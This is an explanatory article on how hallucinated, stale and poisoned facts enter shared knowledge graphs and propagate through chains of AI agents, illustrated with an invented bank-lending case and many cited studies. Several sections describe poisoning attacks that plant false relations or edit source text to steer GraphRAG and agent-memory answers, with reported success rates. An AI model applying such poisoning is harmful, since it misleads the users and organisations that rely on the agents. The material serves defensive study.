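# Hallucinated facts in shared knowledge graphs: how they spread undetected through chains of AI agents

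## Knowledge graphs, shared agent memory and hallucinated facts

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Its points represent things, such as people, companies or drugs, and its named links represent the relations between them. Search engines, online shops and banks run large knowledge graphs. Developers now also connect them to AI agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task, calls tools and acts on the results. Agents working as a team can use a graph as their shared memory. One agent reads a document and stores a fact it found, and another later looks up that fact and builds on it.

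Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write statements that their sources do not support. A hallucination in a conversation reaches one user, but in a shared graph it sits among correct facts, and later agents treat it as correct too. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) recommends graphs as a layer of structure and reliability for agent memory, but warns that a poor extraction can corrupt a graph.

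### Triples, nodes and edges

The term "knowledge graph" has no settled definition. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the phrase to at least 1972 and its current popularity to Google's announcement of its knowledge graph in 2012. They define it broadly as a graph of data that gathers knowledge about the real world, in which nodes represent entities and edges represent the relations between them.

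The smallest unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single fact in the form subject, relation, object. In the triple (Boreal, owns, Acme), the two invented companies are nodes and "owns" is an edge from the first to the second. Every triple about Acme shares the same Acme node, so adding this edge links Boreal to everything the graph already holds about Acme. These links are much of the appeal of a graph, but they are also why a single wrong edge can matter so much.

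Many databases, including the widely used Neo4j, also let developers attach properties to nodes and edges. The Acme node might carry the amount that Acme has borrowed, and the "owns" edge might carry a date and the name of a document. A fact's provenance is the record of its source, author and time. A bare triple has no room for provenance, so developers who want it must add properties or further triples, or keep the facts from each source in a separate named graph.

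A bare triple also cannot express doubt. The main web standard for triples is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), and W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines an asserted triple as a claim that the corresponding proposition is true. A whole graph asserts all its triples together. It is also a static snapshot unless someone adds explicit facts about time. RDF 1.2 can record that someone claims something without asserting the claim, so an agent could store "a news item reports that Boreal owns Acme" and leave the ownership open. This helps only if the agent that writes the fact uses the feature.

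### Three ways agents use a graph

An agent can query a graph through a tool. The model writes a query, the database returns the matches, and the model reasons from them. A query is essentially a triple with blanks. For example, (Boreal, owns, ?company) returns every company that Boreal has an "owns" edge to. Queries can also follow edges over any number of steps, for instance to find the subsidiaries of subsidiaries. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called KG-Agent that repeatedly selects a tool, reads the result and updates its memory. With KG-Agent, smaller models outperformed larger ones at answering questions.

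The second use is GraphRAG. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds passages that resemble the user's question and puts them in the model's prompt. GraphRAG retrieves part of a graph instead. *SEEK* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, writes the retrieval step as

G_q = Retrieve(q, G, k, h)

where q is the question, G the graph, k the number of nodes that the retriever first selects as relevant, and h the number of steps it may then travel along their edges. The resulting subgraph, G_q, goes into the prompt with the question. Suppose a bank employee asks how much the bank has lent to Boreal's group. With k = 1 and h = 1, the retriever starts at Boreal and brings in Acme only if some edge joins the two.

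The system that popularized the name GraphRAG works somewhat differently. *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced it to answer broad questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the steps. At indexing time, the system splits the documents into chunks, extracts entities and relations, divides the resulting graph into communities of related nodes and writes a summary of each community. At query time, a model answers from the summaries. The system therefore rewrites the documents' content three times before a reader sees it, first as triples, then as summaries and finally as the answer.

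Agents can also write to the graph. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists four basic operations on an agent's memory: write, read, update and delete. Some writing is extraction, in which a model turns a document or an observation into triples. Another kind is write-back, in which an agent stores its own conclusion, such as a risk rating, where other agents will read it. Someone could check an extracted triple against the original document, but a written-back conclusion may rest only on other entries in the graph and the agent's reasoning.

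One current system closely resembles the Boreal case. Lyon's *When your agents share a brain* describes a financial services demonstration in which three agents read from and write to a single Neo4j database. One agent checks customers' identities and backgrounds, one assesses credit, and an orchestrator coordinates them. In Lyon's walkthrough, the first agent stores a new customer's details and flags an unusually large deposit as a risk. When the credit agent later assesses the same customer for a $5 million credit line, it finds the flag in the graph, makes a decision, and writes it back. It does this without querying the first agent, which Lyon presents as the main advantage over passing messages. Lyon works for Neo4j, and the account does not test what happens when a stored finding is wrong.

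The research system in *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) processes agents' knowledge more carefully before sharing it. The study ran groups of three agents in separate Minecraft worlds. Each agent kept a private record of its experiences, and every two game days a language model merged the agents' general lessons into a shared graph. The model combined duplicates, resolved contradictions and noted when several agents had confirmed a lesson. Unconfirmed claims still entered the graph, to await corroboration. A new group on a different model survived better and explored further when it inherited an earlier group's knowledge, but an uncorroborated mistake would pass between groups in the same way.

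### Four kinds of false fact

A hallucinated fact is one that a model writes but its cited source does not support. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input the model received. The definition used here is of the faithfulness type. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) applies a stricter version, in which the evidence recorded for an entry must itself justify the entry, and support elsewhere in the same document does not automatically count. Under either version, a hallucinated fact can be true. If a model stores (Boreal, owns, Acme) based on a report that Boreal is negotiating to buy Acme, and the purchase has just closed, the triple is hallucinated but happens to be correct.

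The same false triple can get into a graph in other ways, and the remedies differ.

| Kind of false fact | How (Boreal, owns, Acme) got there | What the cited source shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated fact | The source reports talks, and the agent wrote "owns" | No support for the triple |
| Stale fact | Boreal owned Acme, then sold it, and nobody updated the graph | Support, but a newer source overrides it |
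| Faithful copy of a wrong source | A newspaper wrongly reported a completed purchase | Full support |
| Deliberate poisoning | An attacker arranged for the triple to be there | Anything from no support to a convincing forgery |

Several evaluation schemes draw parts of this distinction. Huaman (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Quality Assessment in the Era of LLMs*, asks separately whether a graph's statements are accurate, up to date, traceable and faithful to their attached sources. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, has separate categories for expired information and for untrusted information that an agent treats as authoritative, whether or not it is accurate. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, define the poisoning of graphs that agents query through tools as an attack in which an adversary corrupts the data but leaves the agents'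 instructions alone, so that sound reasoning leads to a false conclusion. They planted errors in a working graph of software code with 42 million nodes and tested nine models from three providers.

An agent that reads the graph, however, receives the same three terms in every row of the table. The automatic checks that most graphs support do little to tell the rows apart. *TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes three questions about an extracted triple: whether the source text supports it, whether it fits the graph's schema (the rules about which relations may join which types of entity), and whether it contradicts anything else in the graph. (Boreal, owns, Acme) fits any sensible schema, since companies can own other companies. It probably contradicts nothing either, because most large graphs are incomplete, so a missing edge does not count as a denial, and few people would store the fact that Boreal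 does not own Acme. Tzitzikas and colleagues note more generally that logical consistency does not establish factual correctness.

The wording of the original source might have revealed the error, but it is often lost when the information is stored in memory. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied this in text memory rather than a graph, using two commercial products that condense conversations into stored facts. When Kwon planted tentative remarks that a user had been promoted, both products rewrote every one as a confident statement about that user's access rights. A control system that stored the remarks verbatim kept them tentative. Kwon also tested a case without an attacker, where the promotion was real but was later revoked in a conversation the products never saw. Both products stored the outdated promotion as an unqualified fact in all four test sessions. An agent running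 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then approved 69% of access requests with one product and 75% with the other, although the user was no longer entitled to any of them. The scenarios were small and hand-built, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the tests show that a planted claim and one that was once true can end up stored in the same form.

Tzitzikas and colleagues propose that an agent should go back to the evidence whenever its confidence in a stored item falls below a threshold. This is sensible, but it works only if something has lowered the agent's confidence. The agent has little reason to check a hallucinated triple that has no hedge, no date and no conflicting neighbour.

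### Trust chains

A downstream agent is any agent that uses the output of an earlier, upstream agent. A trust chain is a sequence of agents in which each accepts the previous one's output without checking it against the source. The agents do not have to communicate, or even run in the same week, because a shared graph can link them.

Delegation saves effort because the downstream agent does not repeat the upstream agent's work, so having every agent check everything would reduce that saving. Suppose four agents work in sequence and each job takes one unit of effort. If each agent accepts what it receives, the team uses four units. If each first redoes all the earlier jobs, the team uses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and a chain of n agents uses n(n + 1)/2. These totals overstate the effort of checking, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. But checking still takes some effort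 at every link, and a graph that grows for months will hold far more facts than any one agent can trace to their sources.

Agents must therefore choose what to check, and there is some evidence that they choose badly. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to its source record, and let them open two of the records before making a business decision. The memories were stored as text, and the false one was a stale fact set up by the experimenter. It prohibited a certain discount, but a newer record had lifted the prohibition. The main run used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents opened the crucial record in about a fifth of episodes, while picking two at random would have reached it a third of the time. When the prohibition was out of date, 77% of their decisions followed the stale memory.

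The models had little difficulty using the correction once they saw it. In the main run, whenever an agent opened the crucial record, its decision matched the current information (32 of 32 cases). In a follow-up where agents could open four of the six records, they opened the crucial one 89% of the time. The links to the sources were present and correct throughout, so the failure seems to come from how agents choose which records to open when they can open only a few, at least in this small constructed setting.

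### The Boreal example

The following example is invented. A bank uses four agents and a shared knowledge graph to monitor its lending. It has lent 40 million to Boreal and 25 million to Acme, and its limit for any one borrower is 60 million. Loans to a company and its subsidiaries count together towards that limit.

1. A news item reports that Boreal is in talks to buy Acme. An extracting agent reads it and writes (Boreal, owns, Acme).
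2. A risk agent queries the graph, finds that Boreal owns Acme, and adds the two sets of loans: 40 million + 25 million = 65 million. It writes back that Boreal exceeds its limit.
3. A writing agent retrieves both facts and reports that Boreal is 5 million over the limit.
4. A reviewing agent compares the report with the graph, finds that they match, and approves it.

Boreal is actually 20 million under its limit. The only mistake is in the first step, where a possible future purchase became a completed one. The risk agent's arithmetic is right, and the reviewing agent does carry out a check, but against the graph instead of the news item. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) has a separate category for a similar error in medicine, in which a triple presents as unconditional fact something that is true only under certain conditions, such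 as at a particular stage of a disease.

The ownership triple is a hallucinated fact because the news item does not support it. The claim that Boreal exceeds its limit is also false, but it follows correctly from the entries the risk agent relied on. An auditor who compares the claim with those entries will find nothing wrong, and has to go back one step further, to the news item, to see that Boreal does not own Acme.

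## How false facts get into a shared graph

In the Boreal example, one agent read a news item and wrote a false triple in a single step. Most real systems split this work into several steps, often with a separate model call for each. A model finds the entities in a document, works out what phrases such as "the company" refer to, extracts relations, merges entities that appear to be the same, and updates the facts already in the graph. The order varies between systems, and each step can introduce its own kind of error. Except where noted, the errors below arose naturally and involved facts stored in a graph.

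### Finding entities and resolving references

A model first lists the people, companies, quantities and other things that a text mentions. Mistakes at this point can be small and hard to notice. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that extracts net cash of 27.2 billion Swedish kronor from a company report that lists 27.1 billion. The incorrect figure doesn't look wrong once it is in the graph.

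Figures and tables add a step, because a model has to describe them in words before it can extract facts from the description. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this using the graph-building system TRACE-KG on part of an industrial standard for equipment reliability. The system extracted 47 facts from descriptions of figures, tables, diagrams and equations. People checked these facts against the originals and found that five were not supported.

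The model must also resolve references. Suppose the news item continues, "The company lost 9 million last year." "The company" could mean Boreal or Acme, and the model has to choose one before it can write a triple. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case from a paper on child development. The phrase "this association" refers to a link between watching television at 12 months and cognitive skills at four and a half years, and a triple that keeps the phrase as written is useless.

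Models often process long documents in short pieces, and a piece may refer to something without including its name. Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave their models three sentences at a time, plus the previous three for context. Wesslund and colleagues used pieces of five sentences with no overlap. If the text last named a company seven sentences ago, either system has to guess the name or store "the company" as though it were one.

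### Extracting relations

A language model can link two entities because they appear close together, even when the text states no relation between them. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to build a graph from abstracts of diabetes papers. The graph contained the triple (diabetes, has_method, mammography), although the two terms had only appeared in the same abstract. For obesity and diabetes, the model produced seven relations, including "part_of" and "has_component", when only "associated_with" was valid. It also misinterpreted the names of relations. In the medical vocabulary it was using, "has_finding_site" links to a part of the body, but the model produced (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area).

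A model can extract the right relation but reverse its direction. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "CAM6 is the atmospheric component used within the CESM2 climate modeling framework." Because CAM6 is the grammatical subject, a model may well write (CAM6, hasComponent, CESM2), which wrongly makes CESM2 a component of CAM6. The paper's system rejects this triple automatically because its schema requires "hasComponent" to run from a climate model to a component. The same test would not catch a reversed ownership triple such as (Acme, owns, Boreal), because both entities are companies.

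The Boreal error dropped a condition, turning "in talks to buy" into "owns". TRACE-KG tries to prevent this by attaching qualifiers to each edge, which record when, where or under what conditions the relation holds and how certain it is. Abolhasani and colleagues tested what the qualifiers contribute, using 375 factual statements from 25 articles and a graph built by GPT-5. The retrieved part of the graph supported 91.4% of the statements with qualifiers and 82.4% without them, a larger drop than from removing any of the other three components they tested. The experiment didn't measure how many false facts the graph contained, but it suggests that much ordinary text depends on such conditions. The qualifiers are only annotations on the edge, so an agent whose query returns just the subject, relation and object won't see them.

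### Merging entities

"Boreal", "Boreal plc" and "the Boreal Group" should become one node, or the facts about the company will stay scattered. When GPT-5.4 extracted triples for Chen, Jiang and colleagues, the largest connected part of the resulting graph contained only 0.4% of its 10,307 nodes.

TRACE-KG merges entities by comparing their names, descriptions and contexts, grouping those that are close in meaning, and asking a language model which members of each group are the same thing. Similar entities can be different, however. Suppose Acme's finance director is Anna Keller, and a court report describes the fraud conviction of another Anna Keller. A model extracts both facts correctly. If the system then merges the two women, the graph shows that Acme's finance director has a fraud conviction. This error is particularly hard to find because each triple leads back to a genuine document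 containing the right name and relation.

Abolhasani and colleagues checked 249 of TRACE-KG's decisions to merge, modify or keep an entity, in a graph built from three related standards on asset management. They found 222 correct decisions, 11 false merges (4.4%) and 16 modifications that distorted an entity's attributes (6.4%). In a separate sample of 120 entities, TRACE-KG had missed nine duplicates. I expect worse results from news or customer records, since technical standards contain few people who share a name. A false merge also affects every edge attached to either node, so the error rate per decision understates the number of facts that change.

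### Updating old facts

Many systems are better at adding facts than at removing them. Acharya and colleagues write the growth of their graph as

G_new = G_old ∪ T_1 ∪ T_2 ∪ … ∪ T_N

where T_i is the set of triples from document i. A union can only add. Now suppose a newspaper reports that Boreal has bought Acme, and the next day prints a correction: the companies are still in talks. An agent that reads the correction adds (Boreal, in_talks_with, Acme), and the old "owns" edge stays where it was. To remove it, the system would have to recognize that the second article corrects the first, find the edge that came from the first, and delete it or mark it as withdrawn.

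Some systems try to correct facts they have already stored. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces DualGraph, a research agent that searches the web in rounds and keeps its findings in a graph. After each round, it merges or revises entries based on the new evidence. In one task, it first recorded that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people. This reversed cause and effect, and after another search the system changed the relation to "results from".

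That correction happened because the agent was still researching the subject. DualGraph looks for more evidence on edges that have little support, especially edges involving the main subjects of the user's question. In a graph shared by many agents, the agent that wrote an edge may have finished its job months before the correction appears, and perhaps nobody will search for that fact again.

### Audits of extracted graphs

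Shi and colleagues examined all 6,014 triples that DualGraph extracted in an early round of 100 research tasks and classed about 144 of them (2.40%) as anomalous. In 1.48% of all triples, the evidence was connected to the relation but did not state it directly. Another 0.65% had no grounding in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted its direction or meaning. They call only the 0.65% hallucination, but (Boreal, owns, Acme) would probably fall into one of the other two categories, so 2.40% is the more relevant figure.

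Only seven triples, or 0.12%, were both anomalous and used to drive searches before the system corrected them. This is reassuring for DualGraph, but it is little evidence about the bank, whose risk agent reasons from the triples themselves. DualGraph writes its final report from the collected evidence and uses the graph mainly to decide what to search for next, so a bad triple wastes a search or sends it in the wrong direction. Shi and colleagues do not explain whether people or a model judged the triples.

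In Abolhasani and colleagues' audit of TRACE-KG, human judges checked 64 relations from the graph GPT-5 had built. Of these, 32 came from cases where the graph had supported a factual statement and 32 from cases where it had failed to. The judges compared the subject, relation and object of each triple with the passage it cited, which gave 96 judgements per group.

| Judgement | Meaning | Successful cases | Failed cases |
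|---|---|---|---|
| Fully grounded | The passage supports the element accurately | 88 | 77 |
| Over-generalized | Correct, but broader than the passage | 6 | 9 |
| Distorted | In the passage, but with altered meaning, such as a dropped condition | 2 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | No basis in the passage | 0 | 4 |

Misstatements of real content clearly outnumbered inventions. In the failed cases, relations had some fault more often (nine of 32) than subjects or objects (five of 32 each). These counts do not give an error rate for the whole graph, because half the sample came from failures, which made up only about 9% of all the statements tested. Counting elements separately also makes the system look somewhat better than it is, since one faulty element is enough to make the whole triple wrong.

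The newest models in these studies produced similar results. Chen, Jiang and colleagues asked seven models to turn 17 scientific papers on children's mental well-being into graphs, without a schema or worked examples. GPT-4.1 scored the extractions for accuracy from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.83, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.64 and Claude Opus 4.6 4.59. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 3.98, partly because some of its output was malformed. Outright hallucinations were rare. To check GPT-4.1's scoring, five experts assessed 249 of the triples, and their scores were identical to GPT-4.1's 81% of the time.

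However, an average score is hard to convert into a number of false facts. A mean of 4.83 could result if 17% of outputs had a minor flaw and scored 4, or if 3.4% were worthless and scored 0, which would be much worse for a shared graph.

Belova and colleagues report the worst figures. They compared a graph built by Qwen3-32B alone with one built using GraphMERT, an 80-million-parameter model they trained on diabetes abstracts and 28,533 triples from an established medical vocabulary. Given a subject and a relation, GraphMERT predicts words for the object, and Qwen3-32B assembles them into a medical term. A filter then discards any triple that is not close enough in meaning to its source passage. It kept 138,201 of about 1.5 million candidates. A judge model accepted 69.8% of the GraphMERT triples but only 40.2% of those from Qwen3-32B alone.

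The comparison by Belova and colleagues shows that a small specialized model can beat a general one 400 times its size, and that an off-the-shelf model can produce a very poor graph. Their data do not fully support their broader conclusion that practitioners should avoid graphs generated by language models in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. The same judge accepted 79.4% of the triples from Grok 4 Fast, a much larger language model, which is more than it accepted from GraphMERT.

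### Errors at each stage of agent memory

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems that store facts about a user from conversations with an AI assistant. It measured errors separately for extracting facts, updating them and answering questions from them. The benchmark consists of synthetic conversations with 20 invented users, nearly 15,000 reference memories and 3,467 questions, and GPT-4o did the scoring.

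Some errors in the benchmark occur when the system misrecords what a user said. One invented user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, and the system stores that the user dislikes parrots. Other errors start with false details planted in the conversations. There are 2,648 of these distractors, which the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. A system that stores one records the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user. Something similar can happen when agents write their own conclusions back to a shared graph.

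The table gives results for the shorter version of the benchmark, with about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user.

| System | What it stores | Accuracy of stored entries | Distractors stored | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Text | 60.9% | 43.2% | 0.45% | 74.0% | 19.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | Text and a graph | 61.9% | 44.3% | 0.26% | 75.2% | 19.3% |
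| Memobase | Text, no graph | 32.3% | 19.2% | 0.55% | 94.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | Text, model parameters and activations | 59.6% | 55.1% | 0.42% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | Text and a graph | 60.8% | 48.2% | 1.15% | 82.5% | 22.2% |
| Zep | Text and a graph that tracks time | Not measured | Not measured | 0.42% | 52.3% | 21.9% |

Zep has no function for listing everything it stored from a conversation, so its extraction could not be scored. The accuracy column is an average score over all stored entries. Entries that corresponded to one of the reference memories scored much higher, at 86% to 92%, so most of the inaccuracy was in the other entries.

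The two versions of Mem0, with and without a graph, are the closest thing here to a controlled test of adding one, and they performed almost identically. They differed slightly on conversations of about a million tokens, where the graph version left fewer questions unanswered and so gave more correct answers (32.4% against 28.1%) but also more wrong ones (21.8% against 17.3%). HaluMem scores the stored text rather than individual edges, so its results don't measure how many triples were false.

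Every system got fewer than 1.2% of the required updates wrong, but this low rate is misleading because the systems missed many updates altogether. Supermemory made 16.4% of the required updates correctly and 1.15% wrongly, so about one in 15 of the updates it made was wrong. For Memobase it was about one in 10. A missed update can leave an outdated fact in memory, like the "owns" edge that survives a newspaper's correction, but in many cases the system had never stored the old fact and so had nothing to update.

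Chen, Niu and colleagues conclude that errors build up during extraction and updating and then pass into the answers. This is plausible, and systems that extracted more of the reference memories tended to answer better. But the benchmark does not trace individual false entries to particular answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers from the 20 memories each system retrieved, so some mistakes may have arisen only at that step. Several of the researchers also worked on MemOS, which gave the fewest wrong answers.

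### Why the error rates differ so much

These studies put the share of faulty output anywhere from about 1% to 60%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they count as an error. Wesslund and colleagues showed this with a single set of triples that Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted from Volvo's 2024 annual report. They searched each source passage for the triple's exact subject and counted the subject as hallucinated if it was missing, which gave a rate of 65.2%. The rate fell to 1.6% when they used a language model to check the subjects, allowing for rewording and for references such as "the Group".

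Even the lower figure leaves out the error that matters most for the bank. Wesslund and colleagues checked whether the subject and object appeared in the passage and whether the relation was on an approved list, but not whether the passage said that the relation held. An agent that read "Boreal is in talks to buy Acme" and wrote (Boreal, owns, Acme) would get a perfect score.

Belova and colleagues were much stricter. Their judge accepted a triple only if the passage supported it, the relation suited both entities, and the triple added something medically meaningful. The 60% of Qwen3-32B's triples that failed therefore include clumsy and trivial ones as well as false ones.

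The scores also depend on which model judges the triples. The figures above came from Qwen3-32B, which judged its own triples as well as those of other models. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same graphs, it accepted 49.1% of Qwen3-32B's triples, 79.7% of GraphMERT's and 73.3% of Grok 4 Fast's, which put GraphMERT ahead of Grok. But Gemini rejected only 8.0% of Grok's triples, compared with 18.3% of GraphMERT's. It gave no clear verdict on most of the remaining Grok triples, and the scoring counted those as failures.

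A filter's rejection rate can also differ from the graph's error rate. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a graph extracted from a textbook. Two smaller models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, both had to approve each triple, and they removed 1,843 of 8,000, or 23%. That is nearly ten times DualGraph's anomaly rate, but it includes any correct triples that either model wrongly rejected.

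This gap is large in Acharya and colleagues' climate graph. Their checks removed 42% of the candidate triples extracted from 2,000 papers, cutting the total from 39,964 to 23,327. Three people also judged whether the quoted evidence supported each of 1,000 unfiltered triples. If they rejected triples at similar rates, the published agreement statistics imply that each rejected only about 7% to 8%. Most of the discarded triples must then have failed for other reasons, mainly because they did not fit the schema.

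The model and the subject matter explain some of the remaining differences. When Abolhasani and colleagues ran TRACE-KG with different models, the share of statements that the graph supported rose from 75.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 91.4% with GPT-5. No study here tested the same models on several kinds of document with the same definition of error, so the effect of subject matter alone is unclear.

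### Low rates and large graphs

Even the lowest error rates leave many false facts in a large graph. At DualGraph's 0.65%, a graph with a million triples would contain 6,500 that have no grounding at all, and at 2.40% it would contain 24,000 anomalous ones. Acharya and colleagues judged 98.96% of their 23,327 filtered triples correct, which still leaves about 240 errors.

If each triple has an independent probability p of being false, the chance that a graph of N triples contains no errors is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.65%, this falls below one half at 107 triples. Any shared graph of useful size will almost certainly contain some false facts, and a query that combines several edges is more likely to include one.

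Removing duplicates can also raise the share of false facts. Suppose a model extracts 10,000 triples, of which 100 are false. If each correct fact appears five times on average and each error appears only once, removing the duplicates leaves 1,980 correct triples and the same 100 false ones. The error rate rises from 1% to 4.8%. In practice, some errors do repeat. Belova and colleagues saw Qwen3-32B produce the same malformed triples from different passages. Such repetition would reduce the effect, but it would also make those errors look better supported in a system that treats repetition as confirmation.

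## How one false fact affects many queries

A false fact in a knowledge graph can affect any query that reaches it. The false triple (Boreal, owns, Acme) changes the answer to who owns Acme, and also the answers to questions about Boreal's total debt, workforce size and dependence on Acme's suppliers, because these all involve following the "owns" edge. If the bank kept its facts in a plain list, the triple would mislead only people who asked who owns Acme.

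### Paths that cross a false edge

A query that follows several edges needs all of them to be correct. The earlier calculation for a whole graph also works for a path. If a share e of the edges is false and errors occur independently, the chance that a path of k edges contains at least one false edge is

P = 1 − (1 − e)^k

The table applies this to the two error rates Shi and colleagues found in DualGraph: 0.65% for triples with no grounding and 2.40% for all anomalous triples.

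| Edges used | e = 0.65% | e = 2.40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 22% |
| 100 | 48% | 91% |

Few queries follow a path of 100 edges, but a summary of part of the graph can easily draw on that many. P is the chance of encountering a false edge, which is higher than the chance of a wrong answer because the model may ignore the edge or the answer may not depend on it.

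One false edge can also lie on many paths. Suppose a chain of four holding companies owns Boreal, and Acme has eight subsidiaries. The false edge joins five companies (counting Boreal) to nine (counting Acme), so the graph now implies 5 × 9 = 45 false ownership relations. Some databases work out such relations in advance, using rules like "if A owns B and B owns C, then A owns C". Here the rule would add 44 false edges to the one the extracting agent wrote, and all 44 would be valid deductions from the graph's contents.

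*FactNet* (2026) measured how accuracy falls as rules build on one another. Fixed rules, not a language model, assemble its very large graph from Wikidata and Wikipedia, so its errors arose naturally. The share of correct edges was 95.3% for those made by directly joining two records, 91.8% for those derived through one intermediate step, and 88.2% for those derived through two. Each extra step multiplied the share by about 0.96, which matches the formula if 4% of steps go wrong, though two extra steps are a limited test.

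### Merged and split entities

Wrongly merging two entities creates false connections even when no individual edge is false. If two different people named Anna Keller have six and nine edges, merging their nodes creates 6 × 9 = 54 new two-step paths between unrelated things. The path formula doesn't count any of these paths, because every edge is a faithful copy of its source.

The opposite mistake is to split one entity into several nodes, which breaks paths that should exist. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused such splits by changing 60 of the 134,072 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, less than 0.05%, so that the graph-building model, GPT-4o-mini, failed to link different phrases that referred to the same thing. Accuracy on questions about the article fell from 95% to 50% for GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% for LightRAG,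 a similar system. Replacing words with synonyms without targeting these references lowered accuracy by only 10 points for GraphRAG and 5 for LightRAG.

The new GraphRAG graph was about the same size as the old one but kept only 28% of its edges. Some of that turnover may be ordinary variation, because a language model can extract somewhat different triples each time it reads a text. The test was also small. It used 20 to 30 questions per document, so a fall of 45 points is only about nine to 14 answers. The edits did damage mainly by breaking correct connections, so the experiment is better evidence that graph construction is fragile than that a single false fact spreads widely.

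### Highly connected nodes

A false fact about an accounting firm that audits 300 of the bank's borrowers could affect answers about all of them, while one about a company with a single small loan may never come up again.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, planted false relations that several questions had in common. For example, a false claim about the technique used by the malware Stuxnet misleads both a person asking how to detect Stuxnet and a person asking how to stop it. They added the false relations to the source text from which GPT-4o-mini built the graph. Each one affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, depending on the subject. When they aimed for a particular wrong answer, the system gave it 74% to 95% of the time. Answers to a sample of other questions stayed the same.

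Adding more correct facts barely reduced the effect. The planted relations succeeded in 92.5% of cases when the graph covered a quarter of the documents and 89.2% when it covered all of them. This makes sense if the extra facts concern other subjects, because a query about Stuxnet still follows the same few edges.

However, Liang and colleagues also found that graphs resist some kinds of false information better than plain text retrieval does. When the planted text simply stated a wrong answer to a single question, it succeeded 57.6% of the time with GraphRAG and 88.4% with ordinary retrieval on a set of general-knowledge questions. The gaps on three specialist subjects ranged from 11 to 29 percentage points. Liang and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to the extracting model, which sometimes omitted the false statement when it appeared alongside correct information. They add that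 GraphRAG prioritizes relations between nodes with many edges, and the false statements often introduced nodes with very few.

The same priority can therefore suppress an isolated error but promote one involving well-known entities. The Boreal error is more likely to be promoted, because both companies are borrowers and already have loans, directors and addresses in the graph.

### Summaries of whole regions

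GraphRAG's community summaries can bring a false fact into answers that would not otherwise use it. If the model that summarizes Boreal's part of the graph writes that Boreal expanded by buying Acme, that claim can enter the prompt for a question about Boreal's strategy, directors or industry. GraphRAG also builds broader summaries from narrower ones, so the claim may reappear at several levels.

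The 48% in the table is the chance that a model summarizing 100 edges receives at least one false one. The model will leave many of those edges out of its summary. If it kept one in five at random, the chance of repeating a false fact would be 1 − (1 − 0.2e)^100, or about 12%. But models do not choose at random, and a summary of a corporate group would tend to keep a fact such as a change of ownership.

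In another experiment, Wen and colleagues edited a few passages about central entities in *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles on financial crises. The edits averaged between 155 and 334 words per document. The altered content entered the graphs and their summaries, and on average 91% of the targeted questions received the planted answer. The experiment did not separate the effect of the summaries from that of the underlying edges.

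### Why real errors cluster

The path formula assumes that one false edge does not make another more likely. In practice, a model that mistakes which company "the company" refers to may attach every fact in a paragraph to the wrong node, and an inference rule can turn one false edge into dozens. Without the independence assumption, the chance that a path of k edges contains at least one false edge can range from e, if errors always occur together, to k × e, if no two ever do. For 100 edges with an error rate of 0.65%, the range is 0.65% to 65%.

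Clustered errors affect fewer summaries, but each affected summary contains more of them. Suppose 1,000 summaries are each based on 100 different edges, and 650 edges in total are false. If the false edges are scattered at random, about 480 summaries will contain at least one. If they come in groups of ten, with each group inside a single summary, at most 65 summaries will be affected, but each will contain ten or more.

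Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, compared real errors with simulated ones. Seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, extracted club memberships from scanned directories of prominent people. In a sample of false edges from the Tennessee directory, 49% involved a different entity that was already in the graph, often one mentioned nearby. In the Denver sample, 67% came from small misspellings, which created new nodes. Outright inventions made up at most 4% of each of the three samples.

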